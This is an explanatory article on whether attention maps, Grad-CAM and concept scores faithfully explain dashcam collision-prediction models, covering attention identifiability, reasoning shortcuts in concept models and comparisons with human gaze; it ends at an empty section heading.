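# Do attention maps and concept scores show why a vision model predicts a crash or other dangerous event?

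## How the models predict danger and what a faithful explanation would be

Collision-prediction models are neural networks that use video from a camera behind a car's windshield to estimate how likely a crash is within the next few seconds. A driver-assistance system can sound a warning when the estimate gets high. The estimate doesn't show what in the scene raised it, so developers often publish an explanation with it, either a heat map over the video frame or a list of scores for named properties of the scene, such as "pedestrian crossing". The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes who wants such explanations, including developers who debug a model, users who need to know how far to trust it, and regulators who audit it. All of them rely on the explanation being true of the model, and an explanation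 can look sensible without being true.

### From video to risk score

A safety-critical event is a crash, a near-crash or a comparable dangerous event. *ScVLM* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also counts tire strikes, which usually happen when a car leaves the road, and defines a near-crash as a situation that requires an evasive maneuver. Such events are rare. The *ScVLM* footage comes from SHRP 2, an American study that recorded over a million hours of ordinary driving, and contains 1,063 crashes and 6,782 near-crashes. Datasets therefore tend to pool crashes and near-crashes as positive examples.

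BADAS, a predictor from the dashcam company Nexar, shows how the task works in practice. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *BADAS*, define its output at time $t$ as

$$p_t = P(\text{ego-collision} \mid f_1,\dots,f_t),$$

the probability, given the frames $f_1$ to $f_t$ so far, that the car carrying the camera (the "ego" vehicle) will be in a collision within a fixed horizon. The network takes 16 frames of 256 × 256 pixels and cuts them into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels on a side, which makes 2,048 blocks. Each block becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a token. The tokens pass through a stack of layers that mix information between them, a pooling step condenses them into one vector, and a small network turns that vector into a risk score between 0 and 1. When the score crosses a threshold, say 0.80, the alert fires.

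Where to put the threshold is a real trade-off. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, point out that a miss leaves the accident to happen, while a false alarm can cause sudden braking that brings a risk of its own. Average precision (AP) avoids committing to one threshold. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous clips that get an alert. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of pairs $(P_n, R_n)$, and

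$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n .$$

Suppose a test has four clips, two of which end in a crash, and the model ranks them crash, safe, crash, safe. Recall rises to 0.5 at the first clip, where precision is 1, and to 1 at the third, where precision is 2/3. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. The Nexar challenge computes AP on clips that stop 500, 1,000 and 1,500 milliseconds before the event and averages the results.

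A random ranking gets an AP roughly equal to the share of positive clips, so a model's AP has to be compared with that share. Half the Nexar test clips are positive, so chance is about 0.5. Two older academic models, UString and DSTA, get 0.48 and 0.53 there, and the larger version of BADAS gets 0.91. On DoTA, another driving dataset, 327 of the 367 clips that Goldshmidt and colleagues kept are positive, so chance is about 0.89. BADAS gets 0.95 on those clips, only about 0.06 above chance.

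The other common metric, time to accident, is the interval between the score first crossing the threshold and the collision. Longer times are better only up to a point, since a model whose score never dropped below the threshold would get the longest ones. DSTA averages 9.8 seconds on the Nexar clips, whereas ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates would have reacted a median of 1.70 seconds before impact. Goldshmidt and colleagues regard the very early alerts as implausible and expect them to become false alarms on the road.

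Neither metric shows what in the video raised the score. A model can rank every clip correctly using a cue that happens to accompany danger in the test footage.

### Attention maps and Grad-CAM

The layers that mix information between tokens are usually attention layers, and the network built from them is a transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the standard formula:

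$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Learned matrices map each token to a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The product $QK^T$ (the $T$ swaps the rows and columns of $K$ so that the sizes match) holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is large where the two vectors align. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key vector. Very large dot products make the gradients of the softmax almost vanish, which stalls learning. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counters this. Softmax exponentiates each entry and divides by the sum of its row, so each row becomes positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ then gives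 each token a weighted average of all the value vectors. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and a skip connection adds the result to the token's existing vector.

The attention weights are easy to extract and draw, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable. Many vision transformers have an extra token, called CLS, whose final vector feeds the classifier. To make the simplest attention map, one takes the weights that CLS gives to the patches in the last layer, averages them over the heads, arranges them on the original patch grid, and stretches the grid to the size of the frame. BADAS has no CLS token, but its pooling step weights the 2,048 patches with a similar softmax, so the same method works. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) presents BADAS-2.0, a current collision predictor whose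 heatmaps combine attention weights from several late layers.

The trouble with a last-layer map is that by the last layer the token at a pedestrian's position no longer holds only the pedestrian. Every earlier layer has mixed in content from other positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a remedy. They average the attention matrix $W$ of each layer over its heads and mix it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the skip connection, and then multiply the results from the first layer up:

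$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}.$$

A network with two layers, two patches $a$ and $b$, and a readout token $r$ shows how the last-layer map and rollout can differ. In the first layer, $a$ attends only to $b$, while $b$ and $r$ attend only to themselves. In the second layer, $r$ attends only to $a$, so the last-layer map shows only $a$. Under rollout, token $a$ is half $a$ and half $b$ after the first layer. After the second layer, $r$ is half itself, a quarter $a$ and a quarter $b$, so the rollout map gives both patches equal weight.

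To test whether last-layer attention or rollout comes closer to what the model uses, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer text model to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and ranked the words by how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, last-layer attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this ranking and rollout had 0.71. That is a large improvement, but the task was an easy grammatical one, very different from interpreting video. On a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, they compared the maps with input gradients instead. The correlations were 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout, an improvement too small to matter much.

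This is partly because rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores how large the value vectors are and what the other parts of each layer do to them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as an approximate description of how attention passes information along, not an exact account of how the network's internal states change.

Grad-CAM starts from the other end, with the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed it for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer holds a set of feature maps $F^k$, coarse grids whose cells respond to some visual pattern. The user first picks an output $y^c$. For a collision predictor that could be the risk score before the final step that squeezes it between 0 and 1. The method then computes how $y^c$ would change with each cell and averages those gradients over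 the $Z$ cells of a feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ estimates how much feature map $k$ matters for the chosen output. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map $L^c$ keeps only regions that raise the output.

If a network outputs both a risk score and a rain score from one CLS token, the two scores share a single attention map, while Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same distinction for rollout, which estimates what reaches the CLS token regardless of which class the model predicts. Attention weights also have no sign, so a bright patch on an attention map may have lowered the risk score, for instance because it showed a clear road ahead.

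Grad-CAM can be inaccurate even though its maps are tied to an output. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 photographs, measured how the class score changed, and compared those changes with the maps. The rank correlation was weak for both Grad-CAM (0.254) and its predecessor, CAM (0.208).

### Concept models

A concept score is a number that a model gives to a named property of the scene. The strictest way to use such scores is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write as

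$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ turns it into a list of $k$ concept scores, and $f$ computes the output from that list. In a driving version, $g$ might give 0.9 for "pedestrian crossing" and 0.2 for "wet road", and $f$ would combine these into the risk score. Koh and colleagues worked with knee x-rays and bird photographs. On the x-rays, the bottleneck model used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and was no less accurate than an ordinary network, with an error in the severity grade of 0.418 against 0.441. On 200 bird species it was slightly less accurate, misclassifying 19.9% of photographs against 17.5%.

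Because $f$ receives only the concept scores, anyone can overwrite a score, run $f$ again and see how the output changes. Koh and colleagues stress that such an intervention changes the concept's value only inside the model, so it shows what the model would have predicted, not what would have happened on the road. The scores also may not affect the output if the architecture has a second path that bypasses them. A network that computes concept scores in one branch and the risk score in another can report "pedestrian crossing: 0.9" next to an alert and could look identical to the first design on a dashboard, but changing the 0.9 does not affect the alert.

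Developers can train $f$ on the true concept labels, train it on the scores that a finished $g$ produces, or train both parts together on a weighted sum of the concept error and the output error. Joint training gave the best bird classifier of the three, because it lets the network adjust its concepts to suit the task. This adjustment can also cause leakage, which is information in the concept scores that helps predict the output but is not part of the concepts' meaning. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that training $g$ separately reduces leakage.

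All of these schemes need people to label concepts in the training data, and *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that such labels are harder to get than labels for the final answer. A cheaper route uses models such as CLIP, which learned from paired images and captions to turn both into vectors of the same length. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes how developers take a list of relevant concept words from an outside resource and embed each one with CLIP. The concept score is then the cosine similarity

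$$s = \frac{v^T t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|},$$

where $v$ is the vector of the image or clip, $t$ the vector of the phrase, and $\|\cdot\|$ the length of a vector. The value is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Shi and colleagues use this formula to sort events into 16 types of conflict, such as conflict with a lead vehicle or with a pedestrian: the phrase with the highest similarity wins. Their encoders trained on labeled driving events. When developers take the encoders off the shelf, no label from the driving footage ties the score for "pedestrian crossing" to an actual pedestrian.

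Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) works on a network that nobody designed around concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect examples of a concept and a set of random images, run both through the trained network and record the activations in one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v_C$, represents the concept. The next step is a gradient again:

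$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v_C ,$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$ and $h$ computes the chosen output from it. A positive value means that a small step toward the concept would raise the output. The TCAV score is the share of inputs of a class for which $S_C$ is positive. For a collision predictor it could be the share of crash clips whose risk score would rise with a little more "pedestrian crossing".

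Even a random set of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The scores describe a class of inputs, not a particular alert, and they depend on the network having learned the concept. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read bird attributes from an ordinary network, and the classifiers got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, about three times the error of the bottleneck models.

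### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what produced the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person, whatever the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping faithfulness separate from the other things people want from an explanation. They also argued for treating it as a matter of degree, since a yes-or-no standard may be impossible for any method to meet.

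An attention map can be plausible without being faithful. In a hypothetical clip, a car brakes ahead while a pedestrian steps off the curb, and the model gives a risk score of 0.90. The attention map peaks on the pedestrian, where most drivers would expect it to. Erasing the pedestrian from the video lowers the score only to 0.85, while erasing just the lead car's brake lights lowers it to 0.30. Assuming that the edits leave the rest of the picture looking normal, the model relied much more on the brake lights than on the pedestrian, so the map is unfaithful. A map that peaked on the brake lights would have been more faithful, but a reviewer who expected it to peak on the pedestrian might have marked it as a mistake.

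Both mismatches occur in real networks. Kim and colleagues cite work in which maps from networks with randomized weights resembled those from the trained network. Such a map can trace an object's outline well but depend little on what the network learned. Selvaraju and colleagues found the opposite mismatch when they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which are an absurd basis for recognizing a doctor but apparently were what the network used. In the image-search results behind the training set, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network tended to misclassify female doctors and male nurses. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

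A warning system that relies on an accidental cue can fail when that cue is missing. The model in the invented example relies on brake lights, so it keeps predicting correctly on streets where a car usually brakes for the pedestrian. But if a pedestrian steps out in front of a driver with no car ahead, there are no brake lights, the score stays near 0.30 and the alert never fires. A developer who had checked the attention map and found the pedestrian highlighted would have had no reason to expect this failure.

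Driving datasets make such failures possible. The positive clips in the Nexar dataset involve only cars and trucks, because Moura and colleagues excluded events with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and animals. When Goldshmidt and colleagues tested the version of BADAS trained only on those clips, it missed noticeably more events with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles, and more still with animals. This does not prove that the model relies on an accidental cue, since any network does worse on things that were rare in its training data. But the model had almost no chance to learn how pedestrians behave, so an attention map that highlights a pedestrian offers little reassurance about its prediction.

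Mathematical results can show how many different attention maps or sets of concepts are compatible with the same prediction. Comparing an explanation with drivers' gaze or hand-marked hazards tests whether it is plausible. To test what the output depends on, researchers can remove parts of the image, change attention weights or overwrite concept scores. Inspecting explanations by eye takes less work than any of these methods, and its value depends on how often it agrees with them.

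## What theory shows: one prediction, many possible attention maps and concepts

An attention map shows weights the model used to compute its output, but with long inputs, very different weights could have given exactly the same output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call an attention head's weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They proved that the weights are generally not identifiable when the input has more tokens than the head has dimensions, and video inputs have a great many tokens.

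### Different weights, same output

An attention head whose value vectors have only one component outputs a weighted average of single numbers. In a scene with three tokens, a road sign might have value 1, a pedestrian 2 and a lead car 3. Weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 would then give 2.0, and so would weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The pedestrian would be bright in the first heat map and almost dark in the second, yet the later layers would receive the same number.

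The general argument works the same way. Let $a$ be the row of weights for one token, $V$ the matrix of value vectors and $\tilde a$ a change to the weights. The output stays the same when

$$(a+\tilde a)V = aV, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \tilde a V = 0 .$$

The changes that satisfy this equation make up the left null space of $V$. $V$ has $d_s$ rows, one per token, and $d_v$ columns, one per dimension of the head. Each column gives one linear equation in the $d_s$ unknowns of $\tilde a$, so the null space has at least $d_s - d_v$ dimensions.

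BADAS has 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 tokens. If each head has 64 dimensions, as in BERT, the language model that Brunner and colleagues studied, then the attention weights can change in at least 2,048 − 64 = 1,984 independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights must also add up to 1, so the changes must add up to 0, which leaves at least 1,983 directions. The weights can't become negative either, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive.

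The maximum size of the step depends on the weights, and it may be close to zero if nearly all the weight is on one token. In the example, a head that puts all its weight on the lead car outputs 3, and no other weighting of 1, 2 and 3 gives that output.

The assumed head size doesn't matter much. A BADAS token has 1,024 components, so even a single head that used all of them would leave at least 1,023 free directions. The pooling step that supplies the BADAS attention map also leaves at least that many, as long as the vectors it averages have no more than 1,024 components.

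The model computes one particular set of attention weights, which a developer can print. But the proof undermines the idea that a correct risk score means the map is meaningful, because a map that was dark where this one is bright could have produced the same score.

The weights still matter despite the proof. Suppose the pedestrian disappears and that token's value drops from 2 to 0, with everything else fixed. If the pedestrian's weight is 0.90, the output falls from 2.0 to 0.2. If it is 0.10, the output falls only to 1.8. Two sets of weights can therefore give the same output for the original clip but different outputs when the scene changes. In a real network, removing the pedestrian would also change the weights and the other tokens, so researchers have to measure how the output changes.

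### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed stripping out the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They project the attention matrix $A$ onto the left null space and subtract the result:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Proj}_{\text{null}}(A).$$

They call the remainder effective attention. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention: 1/7 for the road sign, 2/7 for the pedestrian and 3/7 for the lead car. These numbers still give an output of 2.

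The new map removes the ambiguity but is hard to interpret. Its weights add up to 6/7, and in other cases some can be negative, so they no longer represent shares of attention. The lead car has the largest weight only because its value is the largest. The projection also erases the difference between a head that would respond strongly to losing the pedestrian and one that would hardly respond. Effective attention therefore describes one fixed set of value vectors and is a poor guide to what would happen in a different scene.

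On Wikipedia passages of fewer than 64 tokens, BERT's raw and effective attention are identical, because there is no null space to remove. The correlation between the two falls as passages lengthen to 128 tokens. Raw attention in the middle layers also peaks on the marker that separates sentences. This peak disappears in effective attention, which fits an earlier suggestion that attending to the marker has no effect.

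At 128 tokens, the null space takes up about half of the dimensions. At 2,048 tokens and the same head size, it would take up 97%, so a raw attention map from a video model may well contain even more weight that does not affect the output. However, this extrapolates from text, and how much weight falls in the null space depends on the trained model.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective attention weights no longer form a probability distribution. It defines another projection, "efficient" attention, whose weights are identifiable and still form a distribution.

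### Whether the model could produce the alternatives

In the null-space argument, attention weights can be chosen freely, but a transformer has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts weights as unidentifiable only if the query-key computation could also produce different weights that give the same output.

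With the keys held fixed, this restriction rules out almost all of the alternative weights that leave the output unchanged. All 2,048 weights of a token depend on one query, which has 64 components if queries are as long as the assumed value vectors. The weights that the head can produce then form a surface of at most 64 dimensions, whereas the alternatives fill at least 1,983. Different keys would let the head produce more of the alternatives, but they would also change the weights that every other token uses.

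*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* still maintains that non-identifiability is more than an abstract possibility for relatively long inputs. Part of the disagreement is about which maps count as alternatives. The null-space count greatly exaggerates the problem if an alternative must be a map that this trained network could have produced, but the count is right if the map only has to lead to the same score. Researchers can also overwrite the attention weights directly, without going through the queries and keys, and record the score.

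### What a late token stands for

Even a unique set of weights would be difficult to read as a map of the road, because the model mixes information between tokens, and attention rollout only tries to account for this mixing. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each hidden vector in BERT. A word's contribution to the vector at its own position shrinks with every layer, though it usually remains the largest single contribution.

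The largest contribution can still be small. If a patch supplies 10% of its late token and hundreds of other patches supply less than 1% each, it ranks first even though 90% of the token comes from other patches.

In another experiment, the team tried to recover the original words from BERT's hidden vectors. They ran 408 text examples with 21,723 tokens through the model and trained a function to map each hidden vector back to its input vector. The input vector in the same example that was nearest to the function's output usually belonged to the right word, but less reliably in the later layers. Similarly, a late-layer token at a pedestrian's position may be recognizable as the pedestrian's token, even though most of its content comes from other positions.

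The content from other positions came mostly from nearby words. BERT's architecture doesn't require this, so BERT must have learned the pattern from text, and a video model may learn a different one. If a video model's content also came mostly from nearby positions, a bright patch would at least point to the right part of the frame.

Mixing is also a problem for maps that combine several layers, as the BADAS-2.0 heatmaps do. Brunner and colleagues point out that a position can hold a different mixture in each layer. Adding up the attention a position receives across layers can therefore combine weights for different content.

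### Right actions from wrong concepts

A similar ambiguity affects concept scores when a model learns its concepts only from labels for the final answer. The clearest case is a neuro-symbolic predictor, in which a neural network extracts concepts from an image and a logical rule computes the label from them. In the notation of concept bottleneck models, $\hat y = f(g(x))$, people write the rule $f$ by hand and training adjusts only $g$, usually with labels for the final answer but none for the concepts.

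*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. In one example, a car follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The table shows three ways a network could interpret the road scene.

| True scene | Correct action | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Collapsed concepts |
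|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Both | Stop | Both | Both | Red light |

All three networks take the correct action every time. Three types of scene require a stop, and a network can map each of them to any of the three concept combinations that give "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings with perfect actions, since the empty road has only one possible reading. One of the 27 has the right concepts and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, if $n_y$ combinations of concepts lead to label $y$, the number of mappings with perfect labels is

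$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}.$$

These are only the deterministic mappings, in which each type of scene always gets the same reading. A network can also give a concept a probability between 0 and 1. If it gives the pedestrian a probability of 1 in every stop scene, it still predicts a stop with certainty, whether it gives the red light a probability of 0.5 or any other value. There are therefore infinitely many of these probabilistic shortcuts.

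More footage doesn't solve the problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that even infinite data can't determine the correct concepts if several combinations of concepts give the same label. The swapped network never takes a wrong action, so training has no error to correct.

Its explanations would still be wrong, because it would report a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian. The error becomes dangerous if developers reuse the concepts with another rule. Both papers use the example of an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If its concepts were swapped, the ambulance would keep driving when a pedestrian was in the road.

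### The count for real driving data

BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam frames with labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 yes-or-no concepts that justify them. Marconato and colleagues counted the possible mappings in their 2023 paper. For going forward and stopping, 7 combinations of the relevant concepts give "forward", 280 give "stop" and 1 gives neither. For each of the two turns, 7 combinations allow the turn and 57 don't. The count is therefore

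$$1^1 \cdot 7^7 \cdot 280^{280} \cdot \left(7^7 \cdot 57^{57}\right)^2 \approx 10^{903},$$

including the one correct mapping.

The number depends on idealized assumptions. The image must fully reveal the true concepts, each combination of concepts must lead to one label, and the network must be able to learn any mapping. Real networks learn some functions much more easily than others, so the count overstates what training could realistically produce.

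Other assumptions make the count too low. The formula treats the concepts for going forward, turning left and turning right as separate groups. If a network's output for the left lane could also depend on the traffic light ahead, more shortcuts would be possible. The count also assumes that every allowed combination occurs in the training data, but there are about 1.2 million allowed combinations (288 × 64 × 64) and only about 16,000 training frames. Most combinations must therefore be missing, which adds shortcuts because the training labels don't constrain what the network does with them.

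Crash prediction could be even more ambiguous, since it usually has only one label. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. If all 1,024 can occur and a fixed rule sorts them into "crash" and "no crash", at least 512 must share a label. Those combinations alone multiply the count by at least $512^{512}$, or about $10^{1387}$.

Many concept models learn the final step $f$ from data instead of using a fixed rule. Marconato and colleagues expect concept bottleneck models to have shortcuts too when concept labels are scarce, though their count doesn't cover those models. But training on driving labels can't push the concept scores from an off-the-shelf CLIP encoder toward a shortcut, because it never changes the encoder.

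### What would rule shortcuts out

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the example with 27 mappings, labeling the concepts in pedestrian-only scenes allows only one reading of those scenes, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 mappings. Labeling two of the three types of stop scene leaves 3, and labeling all three leaves only the correct one.

In the worst case, a guarantee requires labels for every combination of concepts, which is impractical when there are 1.2 million combinations. Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview that a flexible network could fit the labeled combinations and still get the others wrong. Large pretrained models can supply cheaper labels, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts. The overview also describes a method that needs only a few labeled examples of each concept and matches new images to the closest examples. In theory, this removes as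 many shortcuts as full labeling, provided that the concepts form clearly separate clusters inside the network. Concepts that overlap or have no typical appearance may not form such clusters.

Training on several tasks that share concepts also helps. Suppose each scene has a second label for what an ambulance should do in an emergency, when it has to stop only for pedestrians. A scene with only a red light now has a unique pair of labels, "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance. Scenes with only pedestrians and scenes with both still share a pair, so 2 × 2 = 4 mappings remain. The network has to recognize pedestrians correctly but can still be wrong about the red light when pedestrians are present. Each extra task needs its own labels, and it isn't always obvious which task would remove the remaining ambiguity.

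Another option is to make the network reconstruct the image from its concepts, with separate variables for details of appearance. Different types of scene then need different concepts, which reduces the 27 mappings to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This would rule out the collapsed network in the table but not the swapped one. Street scenes are also difficult to reconstruct because they are so complex.

Separate processing is a much stronger constraint, because the pedestrian score can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the red-light score only on whether there is a red light. On an empty road, both scores must be 0. When there is only a pedestrian, the red-light score is still 0, so the pedestrian score must be 1 to make the car stop. By the same reasoning, the red-light score must be 1 when there is a red light, which leaves only the correct mapping.

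Marconato and colleagues tested this on a task with three bits, in which the label was whether the number of ones was odd. That task has $4^4 \cdot 4^4$ = 65,536 mappings that give perfect labels. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor until they had 30 accurate models of each. All 90 models had learned shortcuts, but models with separate processing did not learn any.

This protection depends on the training data. If pedestrians appear only at red lights, the red light alone explains every stop, and a pedestrian score that is always 0 causes no errors. The same weakness appeared in the 2023 paper's tests with handwritten digits. The models had to add two digits but were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, always two even digits or two odd ones. A model can misread 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 and still get all the sums of even digits in that training set right.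 Even with the digits processed separately, the three kinds of predictor had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 85 to 99 out of 100 for the sums and below 1 for the digits. No single additional remedy fully fixed this, though some combinations did for two of the three kinds.

Digits are also easier to process separately than the objects in a traffic scene. The digits come as separate images, so one network can process each in turn. In a dashcam frame, a developer would first have to separate the pedestrian from the traffic light without already knowing which is which. Concepts such as "road clear" describe the whole scene rather than any one object.

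When some mix of remedies reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts to zero, any model that fits the labels perfectly has the correct concepts, according to a theorem in the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues. The theorem still assumes that images reveal the concepts and that concepts determine the label. It also requires that a model can't become more certain of a label by spreading probability across concept combinations that lead to different labels. Common probabilistic methods satisfy this last condition.

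Without such a guarantee, we can't tell from the theory whether a particular trained model has taken a shortcut. The figure of $10^{903}$ is a count of possible solutions, not a probability, and training may favor the correct one. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that predictors can learn the intended concepts even when shortcuts exist, but note that many published experiments have found shortcuts after ordinary training. Measurements on BDD-OIA also suggest that models learn shortcuts.

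Accurate action predictions don't show that a model has learned the intended concepts, because a shortcut leaves those predictions unchanged. If someone has labeled the concepts, developers can check the concept scores against the labels. Otherwise, they can train several models on the same data and compare them. If the models all predict the actions perfectly but disagree about the concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. If they agree, they may still all have learned the same shortcut.

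## Comparing maps with human gaze and marked hazards

Developers can't settle from theory whether a particular map is meaningful, so they usually compare it with where people look while watching the same video, or with a box that annotators draw around the hazard. Both comparisons measure plausibility. They are evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the same things as people, which is usually what's in doubt.

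### Measures of agreement

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the highest point of a map. A hit means that this point falls on the marked object, and

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} .$$

The rest of the map doesn't affect the score, so an almost flat map with a slight peak on the pedestrian gets the same score as one that highlights only the pedestrian.

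Eye-tracking data make it possible to compare whole maps. Researchers blur the recorded gaze points into a map $Q$, then scale $Q$ and the model's map $P$ so that each adds up to 1. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, analyzed eight measures of agreement, including histogram similarity (SIM), linear correlation (CC) and Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL):

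$$\text{SIM} = \sum_i \min(P_i, Q_i), \qquad \text{CC} = \frac{\text{cov}(P,Q)}{\sigma(P)\,\sigma(Q)}, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i} .$$

The index $i$ runs over the pixels. SIM measures the overlap between the maps, from 0 to 1. CC is 1 when the maps rise and fall together and 0 when they have no linear relationship. KL is 0 for identical maps and gets very large when the model's map has almost no weight somewhere people looked. In practice, a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero.

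Suppose a frame has only four regions and a pedestrian is waiting at the right curb. Drivers look mostly at the lane ahead and sometimes at the pedestrian. The table compares their gaze with a model's map and with a map that is the same for every clip.

| | Left curb | Lane ahead | Right curb | Sky | SIM | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' gaze | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | | |
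| Model's map | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Fixed map | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

If an annotator has drawn a box around the pedestrian, the model's map scores a hit in the pointing game and the fixed map doesn't. But the fixed map is closer to the drivers' gaze on the other three measures, even though it can't explain anything about this clip. The model's SIM of 0.80 is also less impressive than it looks, because a completely flat map would score 0.70.

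### Why road scenes need a center baseline

Fixed maps also score well on real data, because people tend to look at the middle of a picture. Bylinskii and colleagues used 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people. A blob at the center had a SIM of 0.45 with the viewers' combined gaze, compared with 0.38 for a single viewer's gaze. The blob also scored better on KL (1.24 against 6.19, where lower is better), partly because one person's few fixations cover little of the picture. The single viewer's gaze scored better on most of the other measures, including correlation (0.53 against 0.38).

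The bias toward the center is especially strong in driving, because drivers watch the point where the road vanishes into the distance. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) measured this in DR(eye)VE, a collection of gaze recordings from real drives. The average of all the training gaze maps had a correlation of 0.51 with drivers' gaze on new drives, and a neural network trained to predict gaze reached only 0.56. In the stretches where drivers shifted their attention away from the center, the average map fell to 0.22 and the network to 0.41. A correlation of 0.4 during one of those shifts is therefore much stronger evidence that a map follows the scene than a correlation of 0.5 over a whole drive, which the average map can match.

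Clips of crashes should therefore be a better test than ordinary driving. *MEDIRL* (2019) notes that attentive drivers regularly look away from the center of the road in accident-prone situations. Models don't necessarily reproduce this pattern. According to *From Scene to Object* (2026), a rival gaze predictor called FSDAM still puts too much weight near the center when the hazard is elsewhere, though this finding comes from inspecting examples.

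The pointing game has the same problem. Always pointing at the center of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC and 27.7% on COCO, two large collections of everyday photographs. One established explanation method, tested with one of the networks, scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC, slightly worse than always pointing at the center. The usual chance level, the average share of the image inside the box, doesn't account for this center bias. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) argues that studies of what the image itself contributes should use a center-bias model as the baseline, not a uniform map.

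Human gaze maps also vary with how they are recorded. In *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017), participants compared DR(eye)VE gaze maps, recorded in a moving car, with maps recorded in a laboratory from people watching the same kind of footage. They preferred the in-car maps in 29% of trials, where 50% would have meant no preference. A model's score could depend quite a lot on which recordings it is compared with.

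### The BADAS-2.0 heatmaps

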